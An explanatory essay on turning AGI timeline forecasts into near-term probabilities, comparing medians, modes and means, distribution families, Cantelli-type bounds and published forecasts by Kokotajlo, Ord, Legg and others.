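# How much near-term probability an AI timeline forecast implies: from a median and a spread to the chance of early arrival

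## What a forecast of an arrival date says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely refers to AI systems that can do most or all of the intellectual work that people do, about as well as people or better. Researchers, companies and forecasting websites publish estimates, called timelines, of when such systems will arrive. An estimate is usually a single year or a number of years from now, sometimes with a margin on either side.

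Many decisions depend on the probability that AGI arrives before a particular date. A ministry considering an emergency plan wants to know how likely AGI is before the plan could be ready, and a student choosing a six-year degree wants to know how likely it is before graduation. Suppose an expert tells them "about ten years, give or take five". This forecast does not give the probability of arrival within, say, two years. A listener can calculate one only after deciding what "about ten" and "give or take five" mean, and guessing what the expert believes about dates outside that range.

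### The curve behind the date

Few people who name a date believe in that date alone. They give some probability to earlier dates and some to later ones, and all these probabilities together make up a curve, the probability distribution. An invented forecaster makes this easier to see. She imagines twenty ways the future might go, all equally likely, and notes how many years from today AGI arrives in each:

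2, 3, 4, 5, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 10, 11, 12, 14, 16, 18, 21, 25, 30, 40, 58

Each of the twenty futures carries 5 per cent of the probability. All the usual summary numbers come from this one list.

| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Cumulative probability | Probability that AGI has arrived by a given date | 5% within 2 years, 30% within 5, 75% within 20 |
| Percentile date | Date by which the cumulative probability reaches a stated level | 10 per cent date: year 3; 90 per cent date: year 30 |
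| 80 per cent interval | Span from the 10 per cent date to the 90 per cent date | Years 3 to 30 |
| Median | The 50 per cent date | Year 10 |
| Mode | The single most likely date, where the curve peaks | Year 5 |
| Mean | Average of all the dates, each weighted by its probability | Year 15 |
| Standard deviation | Square root of the average squared distance from the mean | 13.8 years |

If T is the arrival date, the cumulative probability is F(t) = P(T ≤ t). The answer to the ministry's question is F(2), which is 5% for this forecaster. A percentile date is the date at which F reaches a given probability.

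The forecaster could honestly tell one listener "five years", another "ten" and a third "fifteen" without changing her mind. Her margin is equally ambiguous, since "give or take" might refer to a standard deviation, an 80 per cent interval, or some other range such as the middle half of the probability. Published forecasts also differ in which range they give. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines*, which charts forecasts that various researchers made up to April 2026, relies on guesses or extrapolation to show everyone's ranges as 80 per cent intervals.

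A single point on the curve also does not determine the rest of it. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the AI Futures Project (2026) tried to reconstruct the past medians of Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of its scenario *AI 2027*. For 2018 the only record was an entry on the forecasting site Metaculus, where he had put 30 per cent on machines matching human intelligence by 2040. The project guessed that this "maybe" meant a median of 2070. By early 2020 his figure for 2040 had risen to 40 per cent, and the project guessed a median of 2050. A rise of ten percentage points at one date therefore moved the reconstructed median by twenty years. The guesses may well be reasonable, but they depend on an assumed shape for the part of the curve that Kokotajlo had not written down.

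### Why the most likely year is not the halfway year

The invented forecaster's mode, median and mean differ because her curve is right-skewed, meaning that its late side stretches much further than its early side. It has this shape because AGI, assuming it is not here yet, cannot arrive before today but could arrive very late. The three numbers coincide on a symmetric curve with one peak, but on a right-skewed curve they usually fall in the order mode, median, mean.

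The mean is the latest of these figures because it depends on how late the late dates are. If the forecaster changes her last entry from 58 years to 158, her mean moves from 15 years to 20 and her standard deviation from about 14 years to 33. Her median, mode and 80 per cent interval stay the same, as does her probability for every date in the next half-century. Someone who knew only the mean and standard deviation would think her forecast had changed a great deal, even though nothing relevant to a decision about the next two years had changed.

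The mode has a different weakness, because arrival by the most likely year can still be improbable. In the example that year is year 5, and the probability of arrival by then is only 30 per cent. Actual forecasts show the same pattern. In *Broad timelines*, Toby Ord (2026) describes a curve that Kokotajlo published for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The curve peaks in 2028, with a 27 per cent chance of arrival by that point. Its median is 2030, and its 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to after 2050.

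Confusion between mode and median has produced misleading headlines. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, describes an AI takeoff in 2027. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, the co-author Eli Lifland explains that the dates roughly matched Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication that median had moved later, but everyone on the team still saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, or close to the mode. When the group released a new model some months later, several newspapers reported a delay. According to the AI Futures Project, some of them had compared the old mode with new figures based on medians. Kokotajlo's median did move later by about two and a half years, from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. Counting from 2027 adds another year of apparent delay, only because it compares a mode with a median.

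### When some of the probability goes to "never"

So far, AGI arrives in all twenty futures. Many forecasters would reject that assumption, because a catastrophe might stop research, governments might ban it permanently, or AGI might turn out to be impossible.

If a forecast gives any probability, however small, to AGI never arriving, it has no finite mean, as Koby Lewis points out in a short note, *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* (2026). Lewis had first assumed that "a two-year timeline" referred to the average of the speaker's distribution. But that average is infinite if "never" counts as infinitely late, and undefined if "never" does not count as a date. The only mean the speaker can quote is a conditional one, averaged over the futures in which AGI does arrive.

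The conditional mean can fall when a forecaster becomes more sceptical. If the invented forecaster replaces her last entry, 58 years, with "never", the average of her nineteen remaining dates is 12.7 years, down from 15. Her median is still year 10, because ten of the twenty futures still have AGI by then.

Lewis guesses that most people who state a timeline mean the median, since forecasting sites and surveys with explicit definitions tend to ask for it. But one reader commented under the note that they usually think in modes instead, and that timelines look shorter that way.

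A forecaster who gives some probability to AI never arriving has no date for the highest percentiles. If she gives "never" 15 per cent, her cumulative probability stops rising at 85 per cent, so she has a median but no 90 per cent date. If she gives it more than half, she has no median either. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report a survey from 2012 and 2013 that included this option. They asked about 170 respondents for the years by which machines able to do most human professions would exist with 10, 50 and 90 per cent probability, and let them answer "never" for each. Only 1.2 per cent did so for the 10 per cent year and 4.1 per cent for the 50 per cent year, but 16.5 per cent did for the 90 per cent year. Müller and Bostrom left these answers out of their averages, so the average 90 per cent year comes only from respondents who gave a year.

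The cleanest way to handle "never" is to state two things separately: the probability p that the milestone arrives at all (or before some far-off cutoff), and the distribution of dates given that it does. If G(t) is the conditional cumulative probability, then for any date up to the cutoff

F(t) = p × G(t).

In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that, before 2100, most of the panel will agree that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median year is 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039 and 75 per cent by 2065. Multiplying these conditional chances by 80 per cent gives roughly 20 per cent by 2039, 40 per cent by 2050 and 60 per cent by 2065. These products are approximate, because each input is a median across people, and the same person need not have supplied both. A reader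 who overlooked the condition would overstate each probability by a quarter. The overall probability reaches 50 per cent between 2050 and 2065, later than the conditional median of 2050.

### One person's uncertainty and many people's disagreement

"Give or take five" is ambiguous in another way that matters more for the near-term probability. The five years may describe how unsure one expert is, which economists call uncertainty. If the figure comes from a survey, they may instead describe how far apart different experts' best guesses are, which economists call disagreement.

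The spread between experts' medians can differ from the uncertainty in each expert's own forecast. Suppose two experts both give a median of ten years, but one is almost sure that AGI will arrive between years 8 and 12, while the other has an 80 per cent interval from year 1 to year 50. The second expert gives at least a 10 per cent chance to arrival within a year, and the first gives it almost none. Conversely, a panel's medians can be scattered across decades even though each member's own range is narrow.

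Economists can test how closely disagreement between forecasters tracks each forecaster's own uncertainty, because a few surveys ask for both a best guess and probabilities across a set of ranges. Victor Zarnowitz and Louis Lambros warned in 1987, in a passage that Krueger and Nolte (2015) quote, against using disagreement as a stand-in for uncertainty without measuring both. *What Does Disagreement Tell Us about Uncertainty?* (2015), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog Liberty Street Economics, compared the two for one-year-ahead inflation forecasts in a European Central Bank survey from 1999 to 2013 and found a correlation of essentially zero. After the financial crisis, average uncertainty stayed nearly 50 per cent above its earlier level, while disagreement jumped and then fell back.

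Rich and Tracy (2017), in *The Behavior of Uncertainty and Disagreement and Their Roles in Economic Prediction*, followed individual forecasters in the same European survey and found a likely reason. Some forecasters give wide ranges year after year and others give narrow ones, while disagreement tends to rise and fall across the whole panel at once. The wider literature is more mixed. Rich and Tracy cite one study, of a Bank of England survey, in which disagreement and uncertainty rose together strongly once the data included the crisis years. They reply that disagreement is a useful substitute for uncertainty only if it works in general. Inflation a year ahead is far more familiar to forecasters than AGI, so the correlations themselves may not carry over, but the warning against assuming that disagreement matches uncertainty still applies.

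In the survey by Müller and Bostrom, respondents' years for a 50 per cent chance had a median of 2040, a mean of 2081 and a standard deviation of 153 years. The standard deviation measures the scatter of people's answers, and a few extremely late ones inflate it, since the form accepted any year up to 5000. Mistaking 2081 and 153 for the mean and standard deviation of one forecaster's beliefs would give a one-standard-deviation range starting in 1928. Each respondent's own uncertainty is reflected in the gap between their 10 per cent year and their 90 per cent year.

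### Which milestone, and which end of the year

These numbers can be compared only when it is clear what event each one refers to. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report drafted largely by language models and checked by its authors, lists eight definitions of AGI in use. Some concern work, such as doing most economically valuable tasks at human level, and one concerns effects on society as large as those of the Industrial Revolution. The report also separates the date when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, from the dates when people use it widely and when it measurably changes the economy. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

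Even a technical-looking label can mean different things in different forecasts. For Müller and Bostrom, "high-level machine intelligence" meant a system that does most professions as well as a typical human. More recent surveys of AI researchers use a much stricter definition, under which machines must do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The Forecasting Research Institute's own definition is a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Definitions do not explain all of the disagreement, however. Sarma and colleagues find that people with the same definition, employer and data often reach very different dates.

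A smaller ambiguity is that "by 2030" may mean before 2030 begins or before it ends. When the AI Futures Project charted its members' past medians, it treated "2030" as the middle of the year, 2030.5, because no one had recorded a more precise date. The difference hardly matters for a median decades away, but it can matter for a near-term probability. On 1 October 2026, "AGI by 2028" covers the next fifteen months on one reading and the next twenty-seven on the other.

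## From a mean and standard deviation to the chance in the next few years

Suppose a forecaster clears up the ambiguities in "about ten years, give or take five". She names a specific milestone, expects AI to reach it eventually, and explains that ten years is the mean of her distribution and five years is the standard deviation. The ministry with the emergency plan still wants to know how likely AI is to reach the milestone within two years.

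### The case for two numbers

A mean and a standard deviation take only half a sentence to report, and readers can compare them with another forecaster's figures, or with the same forecaster's figures from last year, as long as the milestone is the same. Gneiting (2009) argues in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* that forecasts of an uncertain future should be probability distributions, but he accepts that many practical situations call for a single number, for reasons such as decision making, reporting requirements and tradition. Adding a standard deviation shows readers how unsure the forecaster is, which answers the most obvious complaint about a single number.

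A mean and standard deviation are also easier to calculate with than medians or percentile dates. Suppose the remaining research will take six years on average, with a standard deviation of three, and that building and testing the system will then take another four years on average, with a standard deviation of four. The means add, and if the two delays are independent, so do the squares of their standard deviations. The total therefore has a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of √(9 + 16) = 5 years, whatever the shapes of the two distributions. Medians do not generally add this way. The mean can also be used to calculate the expected total of a steady cost. With a mean of 10 years, an agency that spends a million a year on preparations until AGI arrives should expect to spend ten million.

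These advantages explain why engineers and economists summarise uncertain quantities with a mean and standard deviation. But these two numbers describe the distribution as a whole. To get the probability for the next two years, the ministry also has to assume a shape for the distribution.

### The calculation with a normal curve

Most people would reach for the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve, because its mean and standard deviation determine it completely. The calculation starts by measuring how far the target date lies from the mean, in standard deviations:

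z = (2 − 10) / 5 = −1.6

A table or spreadsheet then gives Φ(z), the share of a normal curve below z. Here Φ(−1.6) is 5.5 per cent.

Some of that probability is in the wrong place, because a normal curve extends indefinitely in both directions. Today lies two standard deviations below the mean, and Φ(−2) is 2.3 per cent, so the curve gives a 2.3 per cent chance that AGI arrived before the forecast was made. The usual repair is to remove this part and scale up the rest so that it adds up to 100 per cent again:

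P(T ≤ 2) = [Φ(−1.6) − Φ(−2)] / [1 − Φ(−2)] = 3.2% / 97.7% = 3.3%

Cutting off the earliest dates also changes the curve's mean to 10.3 years and its standard deviation to 4.7, slightly different from the 10 and 5 that the forecaster stated. To get 10 and 5 after the cut, one has to start from a normal curve with a mean of about 9.5 and a standard deviation of about 5.5, and the probability of arrival within two years is then 4.6 per cent. The same forecast can therefore give 5.5, 3.3 or 4.6 per cent, even if one always assumes a normal curve.

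### Other curves with the same mean and spread

A distribution with mean 10 and standard deviation 5 doesn't have to be a bell curve. Several other families allow only future dates, and each corresponds to a different picture of how AGI might come about.

In one picture, AGI needs several breakthroughs, one after another, and each is equally likely to come at any moment once the previous one is in place. The total waiting time then follows a gamma distribution. If there are k breakthroughs and each takes θ years on average, the mean is kθ and the standard deviation is √k × θ. Solving for the two unknowns gives

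k = (mean / SD)² = 4 and θ = SD² / mean = 2.5 years.

The forecast now describes four breakthroughs that take two and a half years each on average. For AGI to arrive within two years, all four must happen in that time. At this pace, two years would bring 2 / 2.5 = 0.8 breakthroughs on average, and the probability of at least four is

P(T ≤ 2) = 1 − e^(−0.8) × (1 + 0.8 + 0.8²/2 + 0.8³/6) = 0.9%.

The four terms in the brackets, each multiplied by e^(−0.8), are the probabilities of exactly zero, one, two and three breakthroughs.

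The lognormal distribution belongs to a picture in which factors multiply. The time remaining might be the amount of research still needed, divided by the number of researchers and by the speed at which each of them works. If each factor could be off by some ratio, the errors multiply, and their logarithms add up. A sum of many independent contributions tends towards a normal curve, so the logarithm of the arrival time is roughly normal. The parameters of that curve follow from the stated mean and standard deviation:

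s² = ln(1 + (SD / mean)²) = ln 1.25 = 0.223, so s = 0.472

m = ln(mean) − s²/2 = 2.303 − 0.112 = 2.191

z = (ln 2 − m) / s = (0.693 − 2.191) / 0.472 = −3.17

and Φ(−3.17) is about 0.08 per cent, or one chance in 1,300. The reason it is so small is that a lognormal measures distance in ratios. Its median is 8.9 years, so arrival in two years would require everything to go about 4.5 times faster than in the median case, while one standard deviation on this scale is only a factor of 1.6.

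AGI might also come from a race in which many teams try independently and the first to succeed sets the date. Under fairly general conditions, the distribution of the earliest date tends towards a Weibull distribution as the number of teams grows. With a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 5, a Weibull distribution gives a 2.6 per cent chance that AGI arrives within two years.

The same mean and standard deviation therefore give probabilities from 0.08 to 5.5 per cent, depending on the distribution chosen. A ministry that starts emergency planning at 1 per cent would act on the normal or Weibull figure but not on the gamma or lognormal one.

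### A wider spread

A forecast with a mean of ten years and a standard deviation of five is fairly confident. If the forecaster doubles the standard deviation to ten years, every probability of early arrival rises, though by very different amounts.

This wider forecast also fits the simplest picture of all, in which the chance of arrival stays the same from year to year. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance each year, the chance over two years is 10 per cent plus a tenth of the remaining 90, or 19 per cent. The continuous version of this model is the exponential distribution, and with a mean of 10 years it gives

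P(T ≤ 2) = 1 − e^(−2/10) = 18%.

The standard deviation of an exponential distribution always equals its mean, so the distribution cannot represent "ten, give or take five", but it fits "ten, give or take ten" exactly. For the second forecast, the gamma distribution is also exponential, because the formula for k gives (10/10)² = 1, which corresponds to a single breakthrough instead of four. The Weibull distribution also becomes exponential when its mean and standard deviation are equal.

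For the lognormal, the same steps as before give s² = ln 2 and a probability of 6.5 per cent, more than eighty times the figure for the narrower forecast. For the normal curve, z is −0.8 and Φ(−0.8) is 21 per cent, but 16 points of that lie in the past. Removing those 16 points and rescaling the remaining distribution to total 100 per cent gives a probability of 6.3 per cent.

The close match between 6.3 and 6.5 per cent is an accident. Cutting off the part of the normal curve before today and rescaling the rest raises its mean to 12.9 years and lowers its standard deviation to 7.9. No normal curve cut off at today has a mean and standard deviation of exactly 10. Adjusting the original curve to bring both closer to 10 brings the result closer to the exponential, and the probability closer to 18 per cent.

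### Limits that hold for every shape

Readers who do not trust any of these families can ask for the highest probability that the mean and standard deviation allow. Cantelli's inequality gives the answer. For a date that lies v standard deviations before the mean,

P(T ≤ mean − v × SD) ≤ 1 / (1 + v²).

With v = 1.6, the limit is 1 / 3.56, or 28 per cent. The name refers to a 1928 publication by Cantelli, although *Randomized and Exchangeable Improvements of Markov's, Chebyshev's and Chernoff's Inequalities* (2023) traces the result to Chebyshev's 1874 work.

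The proof is short enough to follow in years. Let D = 10 − T be the number of years by which AGI arrives earlier than the mean. D averages zero, and its square averages 25. Choose any positive number c and look at (D + c)². In every future where AGI arrives within two years, D is at least 8, so this square is at least (8 + c)². In all other futures it is at least zero. The average of the square, which works out as 25 + c², must therefore be at least (8 + c)² times the probability of early arrival:

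P(T ≤ 2) ≤ (25 + c²) / (8 + c)²

This holds for every positive c, so the best limit comes from the c that makes the right-hand side smallest. That value is c = 3.125, which gives a limit of 28 per cent.

Ion, Klaassen and van den Heuvel (2022), in *Sharp Inequalities of Bienaymé-Chebyshev and Gauß Type for Possibly Asymmetric Intervals*, prove that exactly one distribution reaches the limit, and it has only two possible values. *Between Chebyshev and Cantelli* (2010) gives the same two values. In this example, AGI has a 28 per cent chance of arriving after exactly 2 years and a 72 per cent chance of arriving after exactly 13.125 years, which gives the required mean of 10 and standard deviation of 5.

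A distribution with two humps can be plausible. Someone might think that current methods will either succeed very soon or stall, in which case the field would need a decade or more to find new ones. Replacing the two exact dates, which no one believes in, with two narrow humps lowers the probability a little but leaves it far above what any of the standard families give.

The lower limit on the chance in the next few years is zero. A forecaster might be certain that AGI is at least five years away, and expect a constant chance of arrival after that, with an average further wait of five years. Her mean is 10 years and her standard deviation is 5, but her probability for the next two years is zero.

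Ion and colleagues show that if the distribution has a single peak, the upper limit falls to four ninths of Cantelli's, or 12.5 per cent in this case. The distribution that reaches this limit extends 3.6 years into the past, so the true limit for arrival dates is somewhat lower, but it is at least 8.9 per cent. A distribution that gives AGI a one-in-three chance of arriving in exactly 15 years, and otherwise makes it equally likely to arrive at any time before then, puts 8.9 per cent on the first two years. It has one peak, lies entirely in the future, and has a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 5.

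Knowing that a forecast's kurtosis is at most 3 would not tighten Cantelli's limit at the two-year mark for either forecast. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of the distance from the mean, measured in standard deviations. It is high when extreme values contribute a lot to the spread, and a normal curve has a kurtosis of 3. *The Exact Worst-Case Tail Probability under Bounded Kurtosis* (Li, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how much a cap on kurtosis lowers the limit. By that formula, a cap of 3 makes no difference for dates between 0.52 and 1.93 standard deviations from the mean. The two-year mark is in that range for both forecasts, at 1.6 and 0.8 standard deviations. The cap does not help because the two-value distribution already satisfies it, with a kurtosis of 1.95. Even at two standard deviations, the cap only lowers the limit from 20 to 18 per cent.

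Banks face a similar problem when they estimate rare losses. *Assessing Financial Model Risk* (2013) applies Cantelli's inequality to value at risk, the loss that a portfolio has only a small, stated chance of exceeding. For a given mean and variance, the highest possible value at risk is roughly three to four times the figure from a normal curve.

The table collects the results. It includes the log-logistic distribution, which resembles the lognormal but has heavier tails (more probability far from the centre).

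| Assumed shape | Within 2 years, mean 10 and SD 5 | Within 2 years, mean 10 and SD 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, past dates included | 5.5% | 21% |
| Normal, past removed and the rest rescaled | 3.3% | 6.3% |
| Normal, adjusted to keep the stated mean and SD after the cut | 4.6% | Approaches 18% |
| Weibull | 2.6% | 18% |
| Gamma | 0.9% | 18% |
| Log-logistic | 0.2% | 2.4% |
| Lognormal | 0.08% | 6.5% |
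| Exponential | Impossible | 18% |
| Upper limit, any single-peaked shape | 12.5% | 48% |
| Upper limit, any shape | 28% | 61% |
| Lower limit, any shape | 0% | 0% |

A mean and a standard deviation therefore do not determine the chance of early arrival, though they do limit it. A forecaster who gives a mean of 10 years and a standard deviation of 5 cannot consistently believe that AGI is 40 per cent likely within two years. But these limits still allow almost every answer that the ministry would consider plausible.

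### Whether the reasons for a family can settle the choice

If a mean and spread are not enough to determine the chance in the next few years, an argument for one of the distribution families might be. Participants in a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *What's a good probability distribution family (e.g. "log-normal") to use for AGI timelines?*, proposed several such arguments, and their disagreements show how hard it is to find a decisive one.

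One of them thought that people typically assume a normal curve, such as 2040 plus or minus ten years, and are wrong to do so. The usual justification for a normal curve is that the total delay is the sum of many small, independent delays. That justification fits badly with a wide spread, because the short and long delays in such a sum largely cancel out. By the gamma formula, a hundred equal steps with a total mean of ten years would have a standard deviation of one year. A forecaster who states a standard deviation of five years must think that a few big steps dominate, or that the delays tend to go wrong together, perhaps because they all depend on the same funding.

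Another participant called the lognormal a good first guess but considered its tails too small at both ends, and suggested the log-logistic as an alternative. Switching to a family with heavier tails can raise or lower the probability of early arrival. With the log-logistic, the two-year probability rises from 0.08 to 0.2 per cent for the narrower forecast but falls from 6.5 to 2.4 per cent for the wider one. It falls because the standard deviation is fixed and very late dates account for much of it under the log-logistic, so the rest of the distribution must be more concentrated around the median.

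The same participant listed the gamma distribution for waiting until a given number of events have happened, and the Fréchet distribution for the largest of many random values. The Fréchet would suit a milestone that needs many components and has to wait for the slowest, while the Weibull suits one that needs only the fastest of many attempts. Both could be partly true of AI, since several companies are racing and each may need many things to work.

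The argument for a constant yearly chance starts by assuming that we know almost nothing about how AI works. Epoch AI's *Grokking semi-informative priors* explains a forecasting model by Tom Davidson that makes this assumption and treats each year as a trial that may or may not produce AGI. If the chance of success in each trial were known, the result would be an exponential curve, but Davidson assumes it is unknown. In the original report, Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, he begins with Laplace's rule, which treats every chance of success between 0 and 100 per cent as equally likely at first and then updates on the failures so far. He finds severe problems with this starting point and replaces it with a more flexible family of assumptions.

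Laplace's rule is still a useful warning here, because a forecaster who uses it can give a probability for the next two years but has no mean or standard deviation to report. After n failed trials, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1) / (n + m + 1) that the next m trials will also fail. That probability shrinks so slowly as m grows that the average waiting time is infinite.

Other people expect the yearly chance to rise. The participant who objected to the normal curve suggested that the probability of AGI grows in proportion to available computing power, which would take the cumulative probability from 10 per cent by 2030 to 50 per cent by 2035 and 99 per cent by 2040. A critic replied that no one knows the growth rate that precisely, and that averaging over many possible rates would spread the curve out and make 99 per cent by 2040 very unlikely.

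The critic's reply applies to every family, and it matters most in the early tail. Suppose a forecaster is 90 per cent confident in the picture with four breakthroughs, but allows a 10 per cent chance that only one is needed, with the same mean of ten years. Her probability for the next two years is

0.9 × 0.9% + 0.1 × 18.1% = 2.6%,

almost three times the 0.9 per cent from the four-breakthrough model alone. Her mean is still 10, and her standard deviation has risen only from 5 to 5.7. Most of the probability of early arrival now comes from a model that she considers unlikely. Forecasters who calculate with a single family leave out this contribution, and it may well be larger than everything they include.

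The participant who suggested the log-logistic guessed that a forecast from a simple family of distributions would be only about one or two bits less accurate than the best possible forecast. One bit is a factor of two in the probability that a forecast gave to what actually happened, so two bits are a factor of four. That guess may be fair if AGI arrives near the middle of the distribution. But for arrival within two years, the probabilities from the lognormal and the rescaled normal curve in the narrower example differ by a factor of more than 40, which is over five bits.

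A forecast by Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, can be used to compare two families of distributions with a forecaster's own probability for the early years. In the blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (December 2009), Legg gave 2025 as his most likely year for roughly human-level AGI and 2028 as his expected value, or mean. Counting from the start of 2010, a gamma distribution with this mode and mean gives a 5.4 per cent chance of AGI by the start of 2018, and a lognormal gives 1.6 per cent. Legg also gave a 90 per cent probability that AGI would arrive between 2018 and 2036. If he split the remaining 10 per cent equally between earlier and later dates, he gave 5 per cent to dates before 2018. The gamma comes very close to that, but Legg later described his curve as lognormal.

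### Ten years as a mean or as a median

So far, "ten years" has meant the mean. Reading it as the median would change the results for the skewed families, but not for a normal curve with its past dates left in. For example, the lognormal with mean 10 and standard deviation 5 has a median of 8.9 years and a mode of 7.2.

If the forecaster meant that ten years is her median, the lognormal curve moves later. With a standard deviation of 5 years, the mean becomes 11 years and the probability of arrival within two years drops from 0.08 to 0.01 per cent, both small enough that the ministry may not care. With a standard deviation of 10 years, the mean becomes 12.7 years and the probability drops from 6.5 to 1.0 per cent. The ministry would care about that difference, which comes only from reading ten years as a median instead of a mean. An exponential curve is less sensitive to this change, giving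 13 per cent for a median of ten years and 18 per cent for a mean of ten.

Outside the AI debate, readers commonly assume that a forecast is a mean, according to *Interpretation of point forecasts with unkown directive* (2015). Gneiting quotes a warning by the economists Engelberg, Manski and Williams that forecasters asked only to "predict" a quantity may not all choose the same summary number. Some may also shade their answer because they consider an error in one direction worse than in the other.

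Gneiting shows how much can depend on this by simulating 100,000 days of a volatile, strongly skewed asset price and comparing several forecasters. One was a statistician who knew exactly how the prices arose and always reported the mean. Another always predicted a price close to zero, and had a slightly lower average absolute error. The statistician reported the wrong number for this test, because the median minimises absolute error, and in this simulation the median was less than half the mean. Gneiting concludes that anyone who asks for a single number should either specify which one they want or announce in advance how they will score the answers.

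Legg's forecasts show the same problem in the AI debate. *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, in The Decoder, reports a more recent interview in which he gave even odds that by 2028 an artificial agent will be able to handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. His 2009 forecast also gave 2028, but as the mean rather than the median. If that earlier curve was lognormal, its median was around the end of 2026, so his median has moved later by a year or more, even before allowing for any difference between "roughly human-level AGI" and "minimal AGI".

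## The case for stating a broad range of dates

If a forecaster gives the dates by which she thinks AGI is 10, 50 and 90 per cent likely, her listeners do not have to choose between a gamma and a lognormal curve. Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University's AI Governance Initiative, recommends something close to this in *Broad timelines* (March 2026). His argument is mainly about what people should believe. He thinks most people should spread their probability over a very wide range of dates, and that anyone who does so will mislead listeners by naming a single year.

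### Disagreement as a reason for a wide range

Ord begins with the disagreement among well-informed people. In January 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he said something similar was almost certain by 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both camps are taking the evidence into account. Many people with long timelines, who used to see no sign of AGI within 30 years, now expect it in 10 or 20, but the two camps still disagree.

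A forecaster who gives a narrow range has to believe that any expert whose forecast falls outside it is very unlikely to be right. Ord considers this unreasonable if those experts are epistemic peers, meaning people about as well informed and as good at judging the evidence as the forecaster. Between two peers, each sees the matter more clearly about half the time. The experts also come from different fields, and no one person is well placed to assess everything they know.

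Ord adds that many experts hold broad distributions themselves. In 2023 Daniel Kokotajlo, Erdil and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI systems could replace 99 per cent of the jobs that were then fully remote. Their medians were far apart, but their curves overlapped a good deal and had the same lopsided shape, stretched by different amounts. Ord thinks the average of the three would be a reasonable forecast. He also shows a group of published estimates that Epoch AI summarised that year, all with 80 per cent intervals at least 50 years wide.

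### Kokotajlo's curve and Ord's own

Ord's main example is Kokotajlo's curve, which peaks in 2028, because Kokotajlo is one of the best-known people with short timelines. Ord presents his own forecast alongside it.

| | Kokotajlo | Ord |
|---|---|---|
| Milestone | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Transformative AI: able to take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours, and doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress |
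| 10 per cent date | 2027, about 1 year away | About 3 years away |
| Median | 2030, about 4 years away | 2038, about 12 years away |
| 90 per cent date | After 2050, about 25 years away | About 100 years away |

All of Ord's dates are three or four times as far away as Kokotajlo's. Some of the difference may come from the milestones, since Ord's is AI that is already speeding up science. He picked that threshold because plans that mature after it are likely to run into severe disruption. He admits that it is vague, and compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain. Hikers can see the cloud clearly from the valley, but they can't say exactly when they have walked into it. That vagueness matters little for a median twelve years away, but it could matter a lot for the chance of arrival within two years, because people who agree on every fact may still disagree about whether the milestone has arrived.

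Kokotajlo expects AGI soon, but his forecast also includes late dates. One explanation is that he gives a 10 to 20 per cent chance to AI progress hitting a long plateau, according to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, the page for a podcast interview. If current methods stall, AGI may require ideas that nobody has had yet, and finding them could easily take until after 2050.

Ord repeated his median and interval in an interview published in August (Wiblin, 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*). He said he could not rule out transformative AI within nine months, although he thought it unlikely. He also gave reasons for expecting a longer wait. AI systems keep mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows how many more abilities they need to reach AGI. Companies cannot keep increasing their spending on computing power at the recent rate. The biggest recent gains came in areas such as mathematics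 and coding, where a computer can check the answers, which is impossible for most other work.

Since Ord wrote, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) has brought forward the medians of Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland for top-expert AI, the milestone in the table, by about a year and a half. Kokotajlo's median is now roughly the middle of 2029. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened slightly again.

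The August forecasts also assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Previously, the group had never settled whether its dates allowed for governments slowing AI down. On that assumption, Brendan Halstead gives a 60 per cent chance that by January 2030 an AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A reader who accepts his figure but sees a one-in-five chance of a slowdown long enough to rule this out would put the probability at 0.8 × 60, or 48 per cent. Ord's forecast has no such condition, so anyone comparing it with the newer ones has to make this adjustment first.

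### From Ord's percentiles to the next five years

Ord gives three dates, and elsewhere in the essay he puts the chance of transformative AI within five years at about 1 in 5. Readers can therefore check how well the dates alone predict that figure.

A lognormal curve needs two numbers, so two of his dates are enough to determine it. Take the median of 12 years and the 10 per cent date of 3 years. On a normal curve, 10 per cent of the probability lies more than 1.282 standard deviations below the middle, and a lognormal is a normal curve for the logarithm of the waiting time. Its standard deviation on that scale is therefore

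s = ln(12 / 3) / 1.282 = 1.08,

and five years lies

z = (ln 5 − ln 12) / 1.08 = −0.81

standard deviations from the middle. Φ(−0.81) is 21 per cent, which is very close to Ord's 1 in 5.

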